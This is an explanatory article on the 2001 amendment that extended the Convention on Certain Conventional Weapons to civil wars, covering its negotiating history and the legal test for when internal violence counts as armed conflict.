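# The 2001 extension of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to internal armed conflicts

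## The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and its original scope

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons in armed conflict, including landmines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. "Conventional" here means not nuclear, chemical or biological. The treaty entered into force in December 1983 and has 128 parties. It originally applied to wars between states and to wars against colonial or racist rule, but not to ordinary civil wars. On 21 December 2001 the parties amended its first article so that the rules also apply in civil wars and bind every side, including rebels. Rebel groups cannot join the Convention, and the amendment did not require their consent. The law of war has long faced the problem of how states can place duties on an organisation outside their treaty. The same problem arises for treaties meant to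 bind private companies, including developers of advanced AI models.

### A framework and its protocols

The Convention proper has eleven articles, and none of them bans or restricts a specific weapon. They settle where the treaty applies, how a state joins, how the parties may change the text and how a state may leave. Reaching Critical Will's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)*, a guide by a group that follows disarmament talks, likens this part to an umbrella. The weapon rules sit underneath, in annexed protocols. Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, summarised all five in his foreword to the ICRC's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005), an edition of the treaty text:

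- Protocol I (1980) bans weapons that injure mainly by fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body.
- Protocol II (1980) regulates landmines, booby-traps and similar devices. The parties adopted a stricter version in 1996, called Amended Protocol II.
- Protocol III (1980) limits the use of incendiary weapons.
- Protocol IV (1995) bans the use and transfer of blinding laser weapons.
- Protocol V (2003) deals with explosive remnants of war, meaning munitions that failed to explode or that an army left behind.

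Under Article 4, a state chooses which protocols to accept, but it must accept at least two when it joins. It may add others at any later time. Without that minimum, a government could join the framework without accepting any rules on weapons. Delegations argued over the minimum until late in the negotiations. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Conference Working Group on a General Treaty* (1980), dated four days before the conference adopted the Convention, several delegations wanted the minimum of two and others found it unacceptable.

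States have differed in which of the Convention's protocols they accept and when. The UN Secretary-General, as depositary, keeps the official list of parties. The list in the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* shows that the United States ratified the Convention in 1995 but accepted the protocol on incendiary weapons only in January 2009. France joined the Convention in 1988 and accepted that protocol in July 2002, while Israel has never accepted it.

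The 1980 Convention had no system for checking whether states complied. West Germany had proposed a committee of experts to verify alleged violations, and France and Italy formally stated their regret when they signed that the proposal had failed. China complained when it signed that the lack of supervision weakened the treaty's binding force.

Article 1 of the framework convention sets the scope of every protocol except those with their own scope clause, such as Amended Protocol II. Under the other protocols, a weapon rule binds a state in a given war only if Article 1 covers that kind of war and the state has accepted the protocol.

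### Kinds of armed conflict

An international armed conflict is, in the basic case, a war between states. An internal armed conflict is fighting between a state and an organised armed group, or between such groups. Lawyers call this a "non-international armed conflict", though most people call it a civil war. Riots and isolated acts of violence do not reach the level of an armed conflict.

The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 draw the legal line between international and internal armed conflicts. They protect the wounded and sick on land, the wounded and shipwrecked at sea, prisoners of war, and civilians. All four contain the same Articles 2 and 3, which lawyers therefore call "common". Common Article 2 applies the Conventions in full to declared war, to any other armed conflict between states that are parties, and to the occupation of a party's territory, even if nobody resists it. Common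 Article 3 is the only article in the 1949 Conventions written for internal armed conflicts. It has no rule about weapons and sets only minimum obligations for each side: humane treatment of people who take no active part in the fighting, no murder, torture or hostage-taking, no punishment without a proper trial, and care for the wounded.

States supplemented the Geneva Conventions in 1977 with two further treaties, Additional Protocol I for international armed conflicts and Additional Protocol II for internal ones. According to the United Nations, the ICRC drafted both after consulting government experts in 1971 and 1972, then sent the drafts to all governments in 1973. The diplomatic conference on the drafts opened in 1974, and the status of national liberation movements dominated its first session. Developing countries voted together and, with the support of the Soviet bloc, had more than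 two thirds of the votes. They secured the recognition they wanted for wars of national liberation as international conflicts. Article 1(4) of Additional Protocol I includes among international conflicts those in which peoples fight colonial domination, alien occupation or racist regimes in the exercise of their right of self-determination. This definition covers the guerrilla wars against Portuguese rule in Africa, but not a rebellion that aims simply to overthrow the government of an independent country.

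Additional Protocol II and Amended Protocol II have similar names but are separate instruments with separate lists of parties. Additional Protocol II is the 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions on internal armed conflicts in general. Amended Protocol II is the 1996 mines protocol of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

### The 1980 text of Article 1

The weapons treaty grew out of the same diplomatic conference, which passed a resolution in June 1977 calling for follow-up work on conventional weapons. The UN General Assembly then convened a new conference in Geneva. According to the United Nations' *Final Report of the Conference to the General Assembly* (1980), eighty-five states took part across the conference's two sessions, held in September 1979 and September–October 1980.

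Article 1 of the United Nations' *Draft Convention* (1980), the text that the drafting committee agreed, is a single sentence that defines the treaty's scope only by cross-reference. It applies the Convention and its protocols to the conflicts covered by common Article 2, which are wars between states and occupation. It includes among these the situations described in Article 1(4) of Additional Protocol I, which are wars of national liberation. Because the article does not refer to common Article 3, every other civil war fell outside the treaty. The lawyer Maresca (2002) wrote in *Second Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* that, just before the 2001 amendment, the protocols on fragments, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers applied only to international armed conflict, and only the revised mines protocol applied more widely.

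The reasons governments of the 1970s would not accept weapon rules for civil wars are hard to document. The draft of Additional Protocol II included, by consensus, a ban on means and methods of warfare that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. According to the ICRC's *Rule 70. Weapons of a Nature to Cause Superfluous Injury*, part of its study of customary law, delegates dropped the ban at the last moment and without debate, in a package meant to simplify the text. The ICRC found no sign that anyone objected to the rule itself.

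The usual explanation for excluding internal conflicts is political. Governments regard rebels as criminals under domestic law. A treaty that applies the same rules to both sides seems to treat them as equals, and it may give foreign states a pretext to interfere. Developing countries had a further reason for caution. Once they had moved liberation wars into the international category, the remaining conflicts were mostly rebellions against independent governments, including many of their own.

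The declarations states made when joining the Convention support this reading, but only indirectly, because most date from later decades. France, Israel and Singapore each declared that applying the Convention would not affect the legal status of the parties to a conflict. The United Kingdom declared that "armed conflict" does not include ordinary crimes, including acts of terrorism. These declarations guard against recognising an opponent and do not reserve a right to use any particular weapon.

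Military need does not explain well why the rules left out internal conflicts. The ICRC observes that states generally do not keep separate arsenals for foreign and domestic wars, and it found no state that had claimed a right to cause unnecessary suffering in any type of conflict. In 1995 the appeals chamber of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia called it "preposterous" that states should be free to use against their own rebelling nationals weapons they may not use against each other. By then the legal gap was hard to defend on its merits, and it had survived because closing it appeared to concede something to rebels.

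### How a liberation movement could take on the Convention

The 1980 text covered wars of national liberation, in which one side is not a state and cannot ratify a treaty. Article 7(4) addressed this problem.

Under Article 7(2), a state that has not joined the Convention can accept and apply it in a particular war and notify the depositary, and parties to the Convention are then bound by it towards that state. Article 7(4) adapts this rule to a movement fighting a state that is already a party. The procedure depends on whether that state has also joined Additional Protocol I.

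If it has, the movement must give two undertakings. The first is to apply the Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol I, through a unilateral declaration under Article 96(3) of that Protocol, which is open to an authority representing a people engaged in a liberation war. The second is to apply the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and its relevant protocols in the same conflict. Once the movement has given both, the weapon rules apply to that war.

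If the state is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the Article 96(3) procedure is not available against it. The movement may instead accept and apply the obligations of the Geneva Conventions, the weapons Convention and the relevant protocols. These treaties then immediately come into force for both sides, the movement assumes the same rights and obligations as a state party, and the treaties bind all parties to the conflict equally. The two sides may also agree to observe Additional Protocol I on a reciprocal basis.

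Only the protocols that the state has accepted apply, so a movement cannot impose a weapon rule that its opponent declined. The movement, much like a state, takes on obligations under Article 7(4) only by its own choice.

This arrangement was worked out very late. On 30 September 1980, ten days before the end of the conference, the working group's chairman, Antonio de Icaza of Mexico, proposed the wording of Article 1 and three alternatives for the clause on movements. The first would have let any party to a conflict covered by Article 1 bring the Convention into force by a declaration to the depositary. The second would have applied the Convention in liberation wars only where Additional Protocol I already applied through Article 96(3), which would have left out every state that had not joined that Protocol. The third would have accepted, in such cases, a declaration to observe the customary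 law of armed conflict. On 3 October the United Nations working group adopted its report with the matter still open. The final clause appears to combine the first two alternatives. Its first branch resembles the second alternative with an extra undertaking, and the list of effects in its second branch follows the first alternative almost word for word.

Several governments later rejected or limited this route. In the declarations that the United Nations publishes with the list of parties, Israel, Türkiye and Singapore reject all of Article 7(4). The United States rejects only the second branch, which covers states outside Additional Protocol I. The United Kingdom will not consider itself bound by a movement's declaration unless the United Kingdom has expressly recognised that the movement genuinely represents a people engaged in such a war. France states that a declaration under the second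 branch has no effect on the Geneva Conventions beyond what common Article 3 already provides.

All of these states except the United Kingdom also declared that they would apply the Convention in the civil wars that common Article 3 covers, where the 1980 text did not require it. They were ready to restrain their own forces against rebels, but they refused a procedure by which an opponent could claim the rights of a state party. Under the second branch, those rights extend to the whole of the Geneva Conventions, including prisoner-of-war status. Their acceptance of the restraints but not the procedure is the best evidence in the treaty record for the political explanation of the gap.

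### One bomb and two wars

Suppose a state has accepted the Convention and the incendiary weapons protocol, and one of its aircraft drops an incendiary bomb on an ammunition depot in the middle of a crowded town.

In the first war, the town belongs to a neighbouring state that has accepted the same instruments. Article 1 of the Convention covers the conflict through common Article 2 of the Geneva Conventions, so Protocol III applies. Article 2(2) of the protocol prohibits, in all circumstances, attacking a military objective inside a concentration of civilians with air-delivered incendiary weapons. The attack is therefore unlawful even though the depot is a military objective, and even if the attacker aims carefully and gives advance warning. If the weapon were fired from a gun on the ground, Article 2(3) would allow the attack provided that the depot was clearly separated from the civilians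 and the attacker took all feasible precautions to limit the fire to the depot and avoid harming the civilians.

In the second war, the town is inside the attacking state and rebels hold the depot. The rebels want to replace the government and do not claim to be a people under colonial, alien or racist rule. The 1980 text of Article 1 does not cover this conflict, so Article 2(2) of the protocol does not apply and the attack breaches neither the Convention nor the protocol. The same is true if the rebels capture an aircraft and bomb a government depot in the next town. Other law still applies, including common Article 3 and customary rules that protect civilians, but the protocol's absolute ban on using this weapon against a target in a town does not.

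If the rebels are a liberation movement within the meaning of Additional Protocol I and give the undertakings required by Article 7(4) of the Convention, the ban binds both sides unless the state has rejected that procedure. Whether the ban covers the same attack on the same town therefore depends on the cause for which one side is fighting and on a declaration it has made.

A voluntary declaration by the attacking state could fill part of this gap. France had promised to apply all three original protocols in civil wars, so the ban would have applied to French pilots from 2002, when France accepted the protocol on incendiary weapons. The United States' 1995 declaration covers only the protocols on fragments and mines. Such declarations bind the states that make them but not the rebels.

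## How the extension came to be agreed between 1995 and 2001

Governments reopened the 1980 text more because of landmines than because of any concern about the treaty's scope. France asked for a review conference in February 1993, and 29 parties made the same request that December. Doswald-Beck (1996) writes in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that the purpose was to amend the mines protocol after an outcry from non-governmental organisations and some politicians over anti-personnel mines. The question of civil wars came up because many of the worst-affected countries, such as Angola and Mozambique, had suffered civil wars, to which the 1980 protocol did not apply. Stricter rules on mines would not have protected most of the victims unless they also covered those wars.

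The First Review Conference held its first session in Vienna in September and October 1995, and two more in Geneva, in January 1996 and from 22 April to 3 May 1996.

### The bargain over mines

The United States and others wanted the revised mines protocol to cover internal armed conflicts. Matheson, in *Filling the Gaps in the Conventional Weapons Convention*, names China, India and Pakistan among the important states that at first opposed this. Matheson, a former State Department lawyer who favoured the American position, was writing a month before the 2001 conference. By Matheson's account, the opponents argued that the extension would intrude on their sovereignty, and they feared a military disadvantage because their own troops would have to obey the new restrictions while insurgents might ignore them.

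Matheson gives two reasons why the states that had opposed covering internal conflicts gave way. They had to concede that a mines protocol would mean little if it left out the wars in which mines did most harm to civilians, and they obtained protective wording. Amended Protocol II, which the conference adopted on 3 May 1996, applies to the conflicts covered by common Article 3, but no state may invoke it to justify intervening in such a conflict, and applying it does not change the legal status of the rebels. Civil wars had been left out of the 1980 text because governments feared recognising their opponents, and these clauses addressed that fear.

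Agreement on scope came late. At the first meeting of the last session, in April 1996, a speaker was still hoping that it "should be possible", according to the United Nations record.

The bargain left out a procedure that the United States had proposed for investigating alleged violations, including by inspection. The procedure would have applied only to states that chose it, and a state under inspection could have shielded sensitive sites and protected its military operations. Non-aligned governments accepted rules for internal conflicts but refused even to consider the procedure. Matheson reports that they saw it as an intrusion on sovereignty, above all in those conflicts.

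### Why the rest of the Convention stayed behind

The same conference adopted the protocol on blinding laser weapons without extending it to civil wars. The protocol has no scope clause of its own, so the old Article 1 governed it. Timing probably explains much of this omission. The parties adopted the laser protocol on 13 October 1995, at the end of the Vienna session and more than six months before they settled the text on mines. The committee chairman had set aside four half-days for it, to avoid distracting from the mines talks. According to Doswald-Beck, a few states agreed on the most disputed wording among themselves on 3 October and presented it to the others as the only version possible.

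In January 1996 David Davis, a British Foreign Office minister, told parliament that Britain, "in common with other western countries", wanted both the laser and the mines protocols to apply in internal conflicts. According to Hansard (1996), the official parliamentary record, he added that Britain would pursue the matter at the conference's concluding session. At that session the parties extended only the mines protocol to such conflicts.

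According to the summary records in the United Nations' *Final Document* (2001), India's delegate told the 2001 conference that India had proposed extending the whole Convention at the first conference but had found no consensus for it. This is hard to reconcile with Matheson's account, in which India began by opposing the extension even for mines. The two accounts could both be true if India dropped its objection during the talks and then argued that the same rule should apply to every weapon, or if it offered the general extension as an alternative to singling out mines.

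Neither India nor Matheson names the governments that refused the wider change. China and Pakistan are the most likely candidates, since they had resisted the narrower extension and had the same reasons to resist a broader one, but this is an inference. The preparations for the conference also counted against the wider change. The United Nations' *Final Document* (1996) includes a report by the government experts who prepared the conference, which shows that they concentrated on amending the mines protocol. Germany and an Australian-led contact group each gave them a paper on scope, and the experts considered both as part of that work. A proposal to rewrite Article 1 for every weapon raised a larger question than the one delegations had come to discuss.

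### The 2001 negotiation

The first conference had decided that a second should meet by 2001. A preparatory committee held three sessions, on 14 December 2000, from 2 to 6 April 2001 and from 24 to 28 September 2001, with a week of informal consultations in August.

Two methods of extending the scope were proposed from the start. The ICRC suggested a new protocol on scope, because it feared that amending the Convention itself would reopen the text and put other provisions at risk. The United States proposed amending Article 1. Kaye and Solomon, two American officials, concede in *The Second Review Conference of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2002) that amending the main body of a treaty in this way had little precedent in the law of war. The ICRC eventually accepted the American method. During the April session, two professors of international law, Theodor Meron and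 Georges Abi-Saab, held an informal panel for delegates on extending the scope.

Edward Cummings, the head of the American delegation, presented his government's five proposals on 3 April. The first three concerned landmines and the extension came last, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *CCW PrepCom* (2001). Kaye and Solomon observe that the press and public took much less interest in the second conference than in the first, partly because its main subject was a legal improvement rather than a particular weapon.

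By December the Netherlands and the Republic of Korea had joined the United States as sponsors, according to *U.S. Presents Proposals to Strengthen CCW Treaty* (Lubetkin, 2001), a State Department news report. The European Union had proposed its own variant at the September session, with support from Croatia and Switzerland. The Union wanted the principle to be as far-reaching as possible and to enter the Convention at once. By then the sponsors and the Union agreed on the principle, and the remaining differences among delegations mainly concerned protocols not yet written.

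The Second Review Conference met in Geneva from 11 to 21 December 2001 under Les Luck of Australia. Sixty-five of the 88 parties took part. At the opening Luck said that the parties had always made decisions by consensus and never by vote, so one government could have blocked the amendment. The question of scope went to a committee under Rakesh Sood of India, which met seven times between 13 and 20 December. Near the end Russia insisted that the amendment should not prevent states from suppressing terrorism, which led to a dispute over the word "legitimate" in the fourth paragraph. On 21 December Luck asked whether the conference wished to adopt its Final Declaration, which contained the amendment, and no delegation objected.

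The delegations had to draft little new text for amended Article 1. Paragraphs 2 to 6 repeat the scope clause of Amended Protocol II almost word for word, replacing "this Protocol" with "this Convention and its annexed Protocols". Israel had asked for the same language. Paragraph 1 restates the 1980 scope, and only paragraph 7, on future protocols, needed new wording.

### What governments said about the principle

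Maresca wrote that the extension met no opposition in 2001, unlike at the first conference. The summary records support this. Every government that addressed the extension in the general debate was at least willing to discuss it, and most supported it outright. Cummings spoke of "nearly universal support".

China, India and Pakistan, the three states Matheson names as early opponents of the mines extension, all spoke in favour. India argued on humanitarian grounds that restrictions on weapons in international conflicts should also apply in internal ones. China supported an amendment to Article 1, and Pakistan favoured a wider scope. Each added only that the change should not automatically apply to future protocols, or should not constrain them. Cuba took the same position.

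Other delegations gave more general reasons. Sweden said that internal conflicts caused the same suffering as international ones. Poland observed that armed conflicts were now mostly local, and the Republic of Korea called the extension the conference's first task because so many conflicts took place within state borders. Kellenberger, speaking for the ICRC, argued that the change would make clear to armed opposition groups, and to states outside the Convention, that basic standards applied to all armed forces. He added that it would not affect the legal status of any party to a conflict.

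Israel and Russia were more guarded. Israel was "ready to examine" the proposal. Russia was willing to discuss extending the existing protocols but warned against some states keeping the old text while a few others joined an amended one. Colombia, which had been fighting guerrillas for decades, did not speak in the general debate, but on the last day it welcomed the result as a significant step forward for civilians.

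### Testing the explanations

UN News' *Countries extend treaty on conventional weapons to cover internal wars* attributed the decision to the large number of internal conflicts and the humanitarian problems they caused. Several delegations gave the same reason. *The Second Review Conference of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2001), a different article from Kaye and Solomon's of the same title, adds that it would have been hard to argue against the change when most recent injuries, especially to civilians, had occurred in such conflicts. But governments already had this reason before 1995, because of the wars in Angola, Mozambique and Afghanistan, and the first conference still extended only one protocol. The number of civil wars explains why governments found the principle attractive, but not why they agreed to it in 2001 rather than 1996.

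There is little evidence that the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to the extension, although their timing fits better and many speakers mentioned them or the fight against terrorism. The United States had tabled its amendment in December 2000, nine months before the attacks, and Cummings spoke in December 2001 of support that had grown over the past year. No speaker in the plenary debates gave the attacks as a reason for extending the scope. The one clear effect of terrorism on the negotiation was Russia's late intervention, which favoured a narrower amendment. Nor did the attacks make governments generally more willing to agree on weapons treaties. The review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention, which met in Geneva in the three weeks before this one, broke up in an unpleasant dispute and suspended its work until November 2002.

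There is also little evidence that the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, influenced the extension. The Statute made many acts in internal conflicts war crimes, and Kaye and Solomon cite it among the instruments that had narrowed the gap between the two kinds of war. Matheson, however, presents the 1996 mines protocol as a precedent for both the Statute and a later protocol on cultural property in war. No speaker in the plenary debates of December 2001 cited the Statute. The United States and China had voted against it in 1998, and India had abstained, so it was unlikely to carry authority with the governments whose agreement mattered most. As adopted in 1998, it also listed the use of particular weapons as a crime only in international conflicts, not in the internal conflicts that the extension was meant to cover.

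The Yugoslavia tribunal played some part in the agreement. Cummings defended the American proposal with the tribunal's reasoning against a laxer standard for civil wars. This gave the sponsors a respectable argument, but the tribunal had made it in October 1995, during the first conference, and had not persuaded enough governments then.

The record contains much better evidence for the influence of the mines protocol. The European Union and Ukraine both called it a precedent, which the EU said the parties could extend to the entire Convention. Australia pointed out that the protocol already applied to internal conflicts. The dates also fit, since Amended Protocol II entered into force in December 1998 and China, India and Pakistan had all ratified it by November 2001. So each had already accepted binding weapon rules for its own civil wars, in the wording that the amendment proposed for the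 other protocols. After accepting such rules for mines, which armies used widely in civil wars, they could hardly claim that a rule against blinding lasers would violate their sovereignty.

Experience had not yet proved the rules effective. The protocol had been in force for only three years, and at its second annual conference, in December 2000, only 29 of the 58 parties had submitted the annual reports it required. India told the 2001 conference that it needed more time to see how the protocol's compliance provisions worked. The protocol's formula had been tested in the political sense that these governments had accepted it and none of them complained in Geneva that it had encouraged foreign intervention or raised the standing of rebels.

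### The cost of agreeing

One explanation for the agreement is that the extension placed few new limits on armed forces. This is the hardest explanation to document, because no delegation gave it as a reason for its support, so the case rests on what the protocols covered. When the American government sent Protocol I, the ban on undetectable fragments, to the Senate in 1994, it knew of no significant attempt to develop such a weapon and said that the ban "in no way constrains U.S. military options", as Kaye and Solomon record. In September 1995, before the parties adopted Protocol IV, the Pentagon prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently. The stricter mine rules of Amended Protocol II already applied in civil wars for any state that had joined it.

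Incendiary weapons were the exception, since armies did use them. The amendment would extend Protocol III's limits on these weapons to civil wars, but only for states that had accepted that protocol, and the United States, the main sponsor, had not yet done so. Russia had ratified the original protocols but not yet the amended one on mines, and it was fighting a war in Chechnya. Accepting the amendment would have placed new treaty limits on mines and incendiaries in that war. Russia was more cautious than the United States, as one would expect if states weighed how much the amendment would restrict them.

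The other proposals at the conference provide a better test, because the same governments considered them under the same practice of consensus. Boese reported in *CCW Review Conference Adopts New Measure* that the parties put off final decisions on four other leading proposals.

| Proposal | What it would have required | Result in December 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Extension to internal conflicts | Applying existing weapon rules in civil wars | Adopted |
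| Anti-vehicle mines | Making all of them detectable, and fitting those delivered from a distance with devices that disable them | Further study by government experts |
| Explosive remnants of war | Clearing munitions or helping to clear them, warning civilians, and making munitions more reliable | Further study by government experts, who could recommend negotiations |
| Small-calibre ammunition | Limiting the energy that a bullet releases in the body | Informal meetings of interested states |
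| Compliance | Various forms of reporting, consultation and fact-finding | Consultations by the next meeting's chairman |

The proposal on anti-vehicle mines is the closest comparison to the extension. The United States was a leading sponsor of both. It and Denmark had first put the mines proposal forward in 1995, so governments had had as long to consider it as the extension. By the end, the mines proposal had twelve sponsors, four times as many as the extension. There was also a humanitarian case for it, since ICRC research showed that such mines killed aid workers and blocked relief convoys.

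The proposal on anti-vehicle mines differed in that it would have required armies to change their equipment. According to Lubetkin's report, each mine would have had to give a detection signal at least as strong as that of eight grams of iron. Among mines delivered from a distance, for example by aircraft or artillery, no more than one in ten could fail to destroy or neutralise itself within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand could still work after 120 days.

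China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, called anti-vehicle mines a crucial and irreplaceable means of defence for many countries. He objected that the proposed technical standards were based on the existing equipment of only a few countries. Those countries would take on no new obligations, he said, while developing countries would face intolerable costs. Cuba also cited the technical and financial burden. India said that several parties had legitimate military reasons not to treat these mines like anti-personnel mines. The proposal was for a new protocol that would bind only the states that joined it, but its opponents still objected. The freedom to stay outside the amendment therefore cannot by itself explain why the extension passed.

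The extension did not require armies to redesign weapons or replace stockpiles. It limited how governments could fight rebels, but those governments had already accepted such a limit for mines in 1996. They also did not have to accept outside scrutiny. In 2001, China considered on-site investigation premature, and India called intrusive compliance mechanisms impractical and possibly counter-productive. Matheson had attributed the same resistance in 1995–96 to fear that inspectors would examine military operations in progress. An amendment that tied the wider scope to inspections would probably have failed.

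## Which violence the amended article covers

Paragraph 2 of amended Article 1 extends the Convention and its protocols to the situations covered by common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions. It excludes "internal disturbances and tensions", such as riots and "isolated and sporadic acts of violence", because they are not armed conflicts. The paragraph does not specify how much violence amounts to an armed conflict. The civil wars that led governments to reopen the treaty, such as those in Angola and Mozambique, plainly qualified, but much political violence is harder to classify.

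### A lower threshold than Additional Protocol II

The second sentence of paragraph 2 comes from Additional Protocol II, the 1977 treaty on internal conflicts. The CCW Review Conference's *Amended Protocol II* had already used it for mines in 1996. Both times, the drafters kept the 1977 treaty's exclusion of riots but dropped its conditions for a conflict to be covered.

Additional Protocol II applies only when a state's own armed forces are fighting dissident forces or another organised group on its territory. The group must have a responsible command and control enough territory to carry out sustained and concerted military operations and to apply the Protocol. A guerrilla force that strikes and withdraws may never meet these conditions. Fighting between two rebel groups is not covered, because one side must be the government.

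Common Article 3 has none of these conditions. Kaye and Solomon point out that an army can therefore have obligations under common Article 3 and the Convention in a war that Additional Protocol II does not cover. By their account, every later treaty on internal armed conflicts has dropped the 1977 threshold, and nobody has seriously tried to bring it back.

Insurgents who hold no territory are often the ones who rely most on mines and booby-traps, and a territorial test would have excluded them. It would also have given governments, which are already reluctant to admit that rebels control territory, another reason to deny it.

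Paragraph 3, which binds each party to the conflict, refers to armed conflicts "not of an international character" without mentioning common Article 3, so a government might argue that it covers a narrower class of wars than paragraph 2. When Mexico accepted the amendment in May 2003, it recorded its understanding that the conflicts in paragraph 3 are those of common Article 3, according to *Amendment to Article I of the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. The page lists no objection from any other party.

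### The test of intensity and organisation

Judges have supplied the definition of armed conflict that the treaties lack. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb charged with crimes in the Prijedor region of Bosnia, argued before the Yugoslavia tribunal that there was no armed conflict in the region at the time of the alleged crimes. The appeals chamber rejected this argument on 2 October 1995. It held that an armed conflict exists whenever states resort to armed force against each other, or when there is "protracted armed violence between governmental authorities and organized armed groups or between such groups" within a state.

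Almost any use of force between states counts as an armed conflict. Within a state, the violence must reach a certain intensity, and the non-state side must be organised to a certain degree. The trial judges in the Tadić case explained in 1997 that these two requirements distinguish armed conflict from banditry, short-lived and unorganised insurrections, and terrorist activities.

Later trial chambers of the tribunal, above all in *Limaj* (2005), *Haradinaj* (2008) and *Boškoski* (2008), worked out what to look for:

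- For intensity, they considered the number, length and seriousness of clashes, the weapons and munitions in use, how many fighters took part and of what kind, the casualties, the destruction, the number of civilians who fled, and whether the UN Security Council had become involved.
- For organisation, they considered whether the group had a command structure, disciplinary rules and a headquarters, whether it could obtain weapons, recruits and training, whether it could plan and supply military operations, and whether it could speak with one voice and negotiate a ceasefire.

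The judges weighed these indicators together, and none is essential. Control of territory is one sign of organisation, but a group can qualify without it.

The *Haradinaj* judges read "protracted" as referring more to intensity than to time, although the word suggests a minimum duration. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights went further in 1997, when it applied common Article 3 to a battle of about thirty hours at La Tablada, an Argentine army barracks that some forty attackers had stormed in January 1989. The Commission relied on the planned, military character of the attack and on the army's direct part in the fighting. La Tablada is probably at the lower limit of what counts as an internal armed conflict, and a more cautious court might have called it an isolated act of violence.

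The test is easier to apply afterwards than at the time. The judges in *Haradinaj* decided that the violence in Kosovo had become an armed conflict by 22 April 1998, while those in *Limaj* were satisfied only that it had done so before the end of May. Both chambers had years of evidence and argument, whereas an officer in Kosovo that April had to decide which rules applied using partial reports.

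### Petrol bombs, cartels, rival groups and strikes abroad

A petrol bomb is an incendiary weapon under Protocol III, which defines such weapons as those primarily designed to start fires or burn people with a burning substance delivered on the target (reproduced in Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, *An Amendment and Three Protocols to the 1980 Conventional Weapons Convention*, 2008). A high-explosive shell that happens to start fires does not meet this definition. But Protocol III does not apply when rioters throw petrol bombs at the police, however many they throw, because a crowd has no command structure and paragraph 2 of the amended article excludes riots by name. The throwers face charges of arson or attempted murder under ordinary criminal law.

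Protocol III's limits on incendiary attacks among civilians do apply if an organised armed group throws the same bottle during a civil war, at an army post in the middle of a crowded market. If the group drops the bottle from a drone, the absolute ban on air-delivered incendiaries in such places presumably applies too.

It is less clear whether the article covers violence involving criminal cartels. Some cartels have a hierarchy, military rifles and armoured vehicles, and in the Mexican state of Michoacán their gunmen have laid improvised mines and dropped explosives from drones. The *Limaj* judges held that a group's purpose is irrelevant to the test, so cartels are not excluded for seeking money rather than political power. A stronger reason for doubt is that cartels split and re-form, which makes it hard to show that one group has a stable command. Much of their killing also consists of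 murders rather than combat between organised forces. If a particular cartel and the army did fight often and hard enough, the Convention's rules on mines and booby-traps would apply to both.

A serious objection to classifying cartel violence as armed conflict is that the law of war, though it adds limits on weapons, also lets soldiers kill enemy fighters on sight. Police may normally use lethal force only to protect life, so someone who wants fewer deaths may reasonably prefer to keep the problem within criminal law. This preference has no bearing on the *Tadić* test, which depends only on the facts of the fighting.

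Amended Article 1 covers fighting between two armed groups even if the government stays out, because the *Tadić* formula expressly includes it. Colombia accepted the amendment in May 2009. In January 2025 the ELN, a guerrilla army, attacked a rival faction of former FARC rebels in the Catatumbo region, and tens of thousands of people fled. The Convention's weapon rules could apply between those two groups under the amended article, although Additional Protocol II could not.

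In the fourth case, a state attacks an armed group on another state's territory. Common Article 3 refers to a conflict "occurring in the territory of one of the High Contracting Parties", and some governments once read this as limiting the article to wars inside a single country. The United States Supreme Court read it more broadly in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), applying it to the American conflict with al-Qaeda because that was not a conflict between nations. Every state has joined the Geneva Conventions, so almost any battlefield on land lies in a party's territory.

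Paragraph 3 repeats the phrase limiting it to conflicts in the territory of a party, but here that means a party to the weapons Convention, which has fewer parties than the Geneva Conventions. A state bound by the amendment might bomb a group in a country outside the Convention, as Yemen was when it sent observers to the 2001 conference. On the better reading, the attacking state must still obey the protocols it has accepted, because paragraph 2 contains no territorial limit of its own, but paragraph 3 does not clearly bind the group.

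If the country under attack has not consented, there may also be an international armed conflict between the two states, which paragraph 1 covers. Governments and scholars disagree about when an attack without consent creates such a conflict. Before 2001, the answer could determine whether most of the protocols applied, but it matters much less for two states that have accepted both the amendment and the relevant protocol.

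If the local government has invited the strikes, the foreign air force may bomb only occasionally, and it is unclear whether its own attacks must reach the required intensity or whether it simply joins an existing war. The law on this is still developing. According to Fortin (2026), in *If it ain’t broke, don’t fix it*, coalitions and one party's support for another were among the main subjects the ICRC revised in its commentary on common Article 3.

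### Weapons banned in war but lawful in policing

Below the threshold of armed conflict, a state may sometimes use a weapon that it could not use in battle. The best-known example is the expanding bullet, which many police forces issue today. It flattens in the body and makes a larger wound. The Convention does not regulate such bullets. The governments that signed a declaration at The Hague in 1899 agreed not to use them, but only in wars among themselves.

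A police officer who faces a suicide bomber or a hostage-taker needs to stop that person at once, and an expanding bullet is more likely to do so than an ordinary one. It is also less likely to pass through the target or ricochet into a bystander. Most soldiers in battle need only put an opponent out of action, which an ordinary bullet usually does, so the larger wound from an expanding bullet adds suffering for little military gain. The ICRC also argues that police normally fire expanding bullets from weapons that deposit less energy in the body than a rifle does. Similarly, the Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use tear gas against rioters but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare, partly because troops under a gas attack may assume the gas is lethal and respond with a deadlier weapon.

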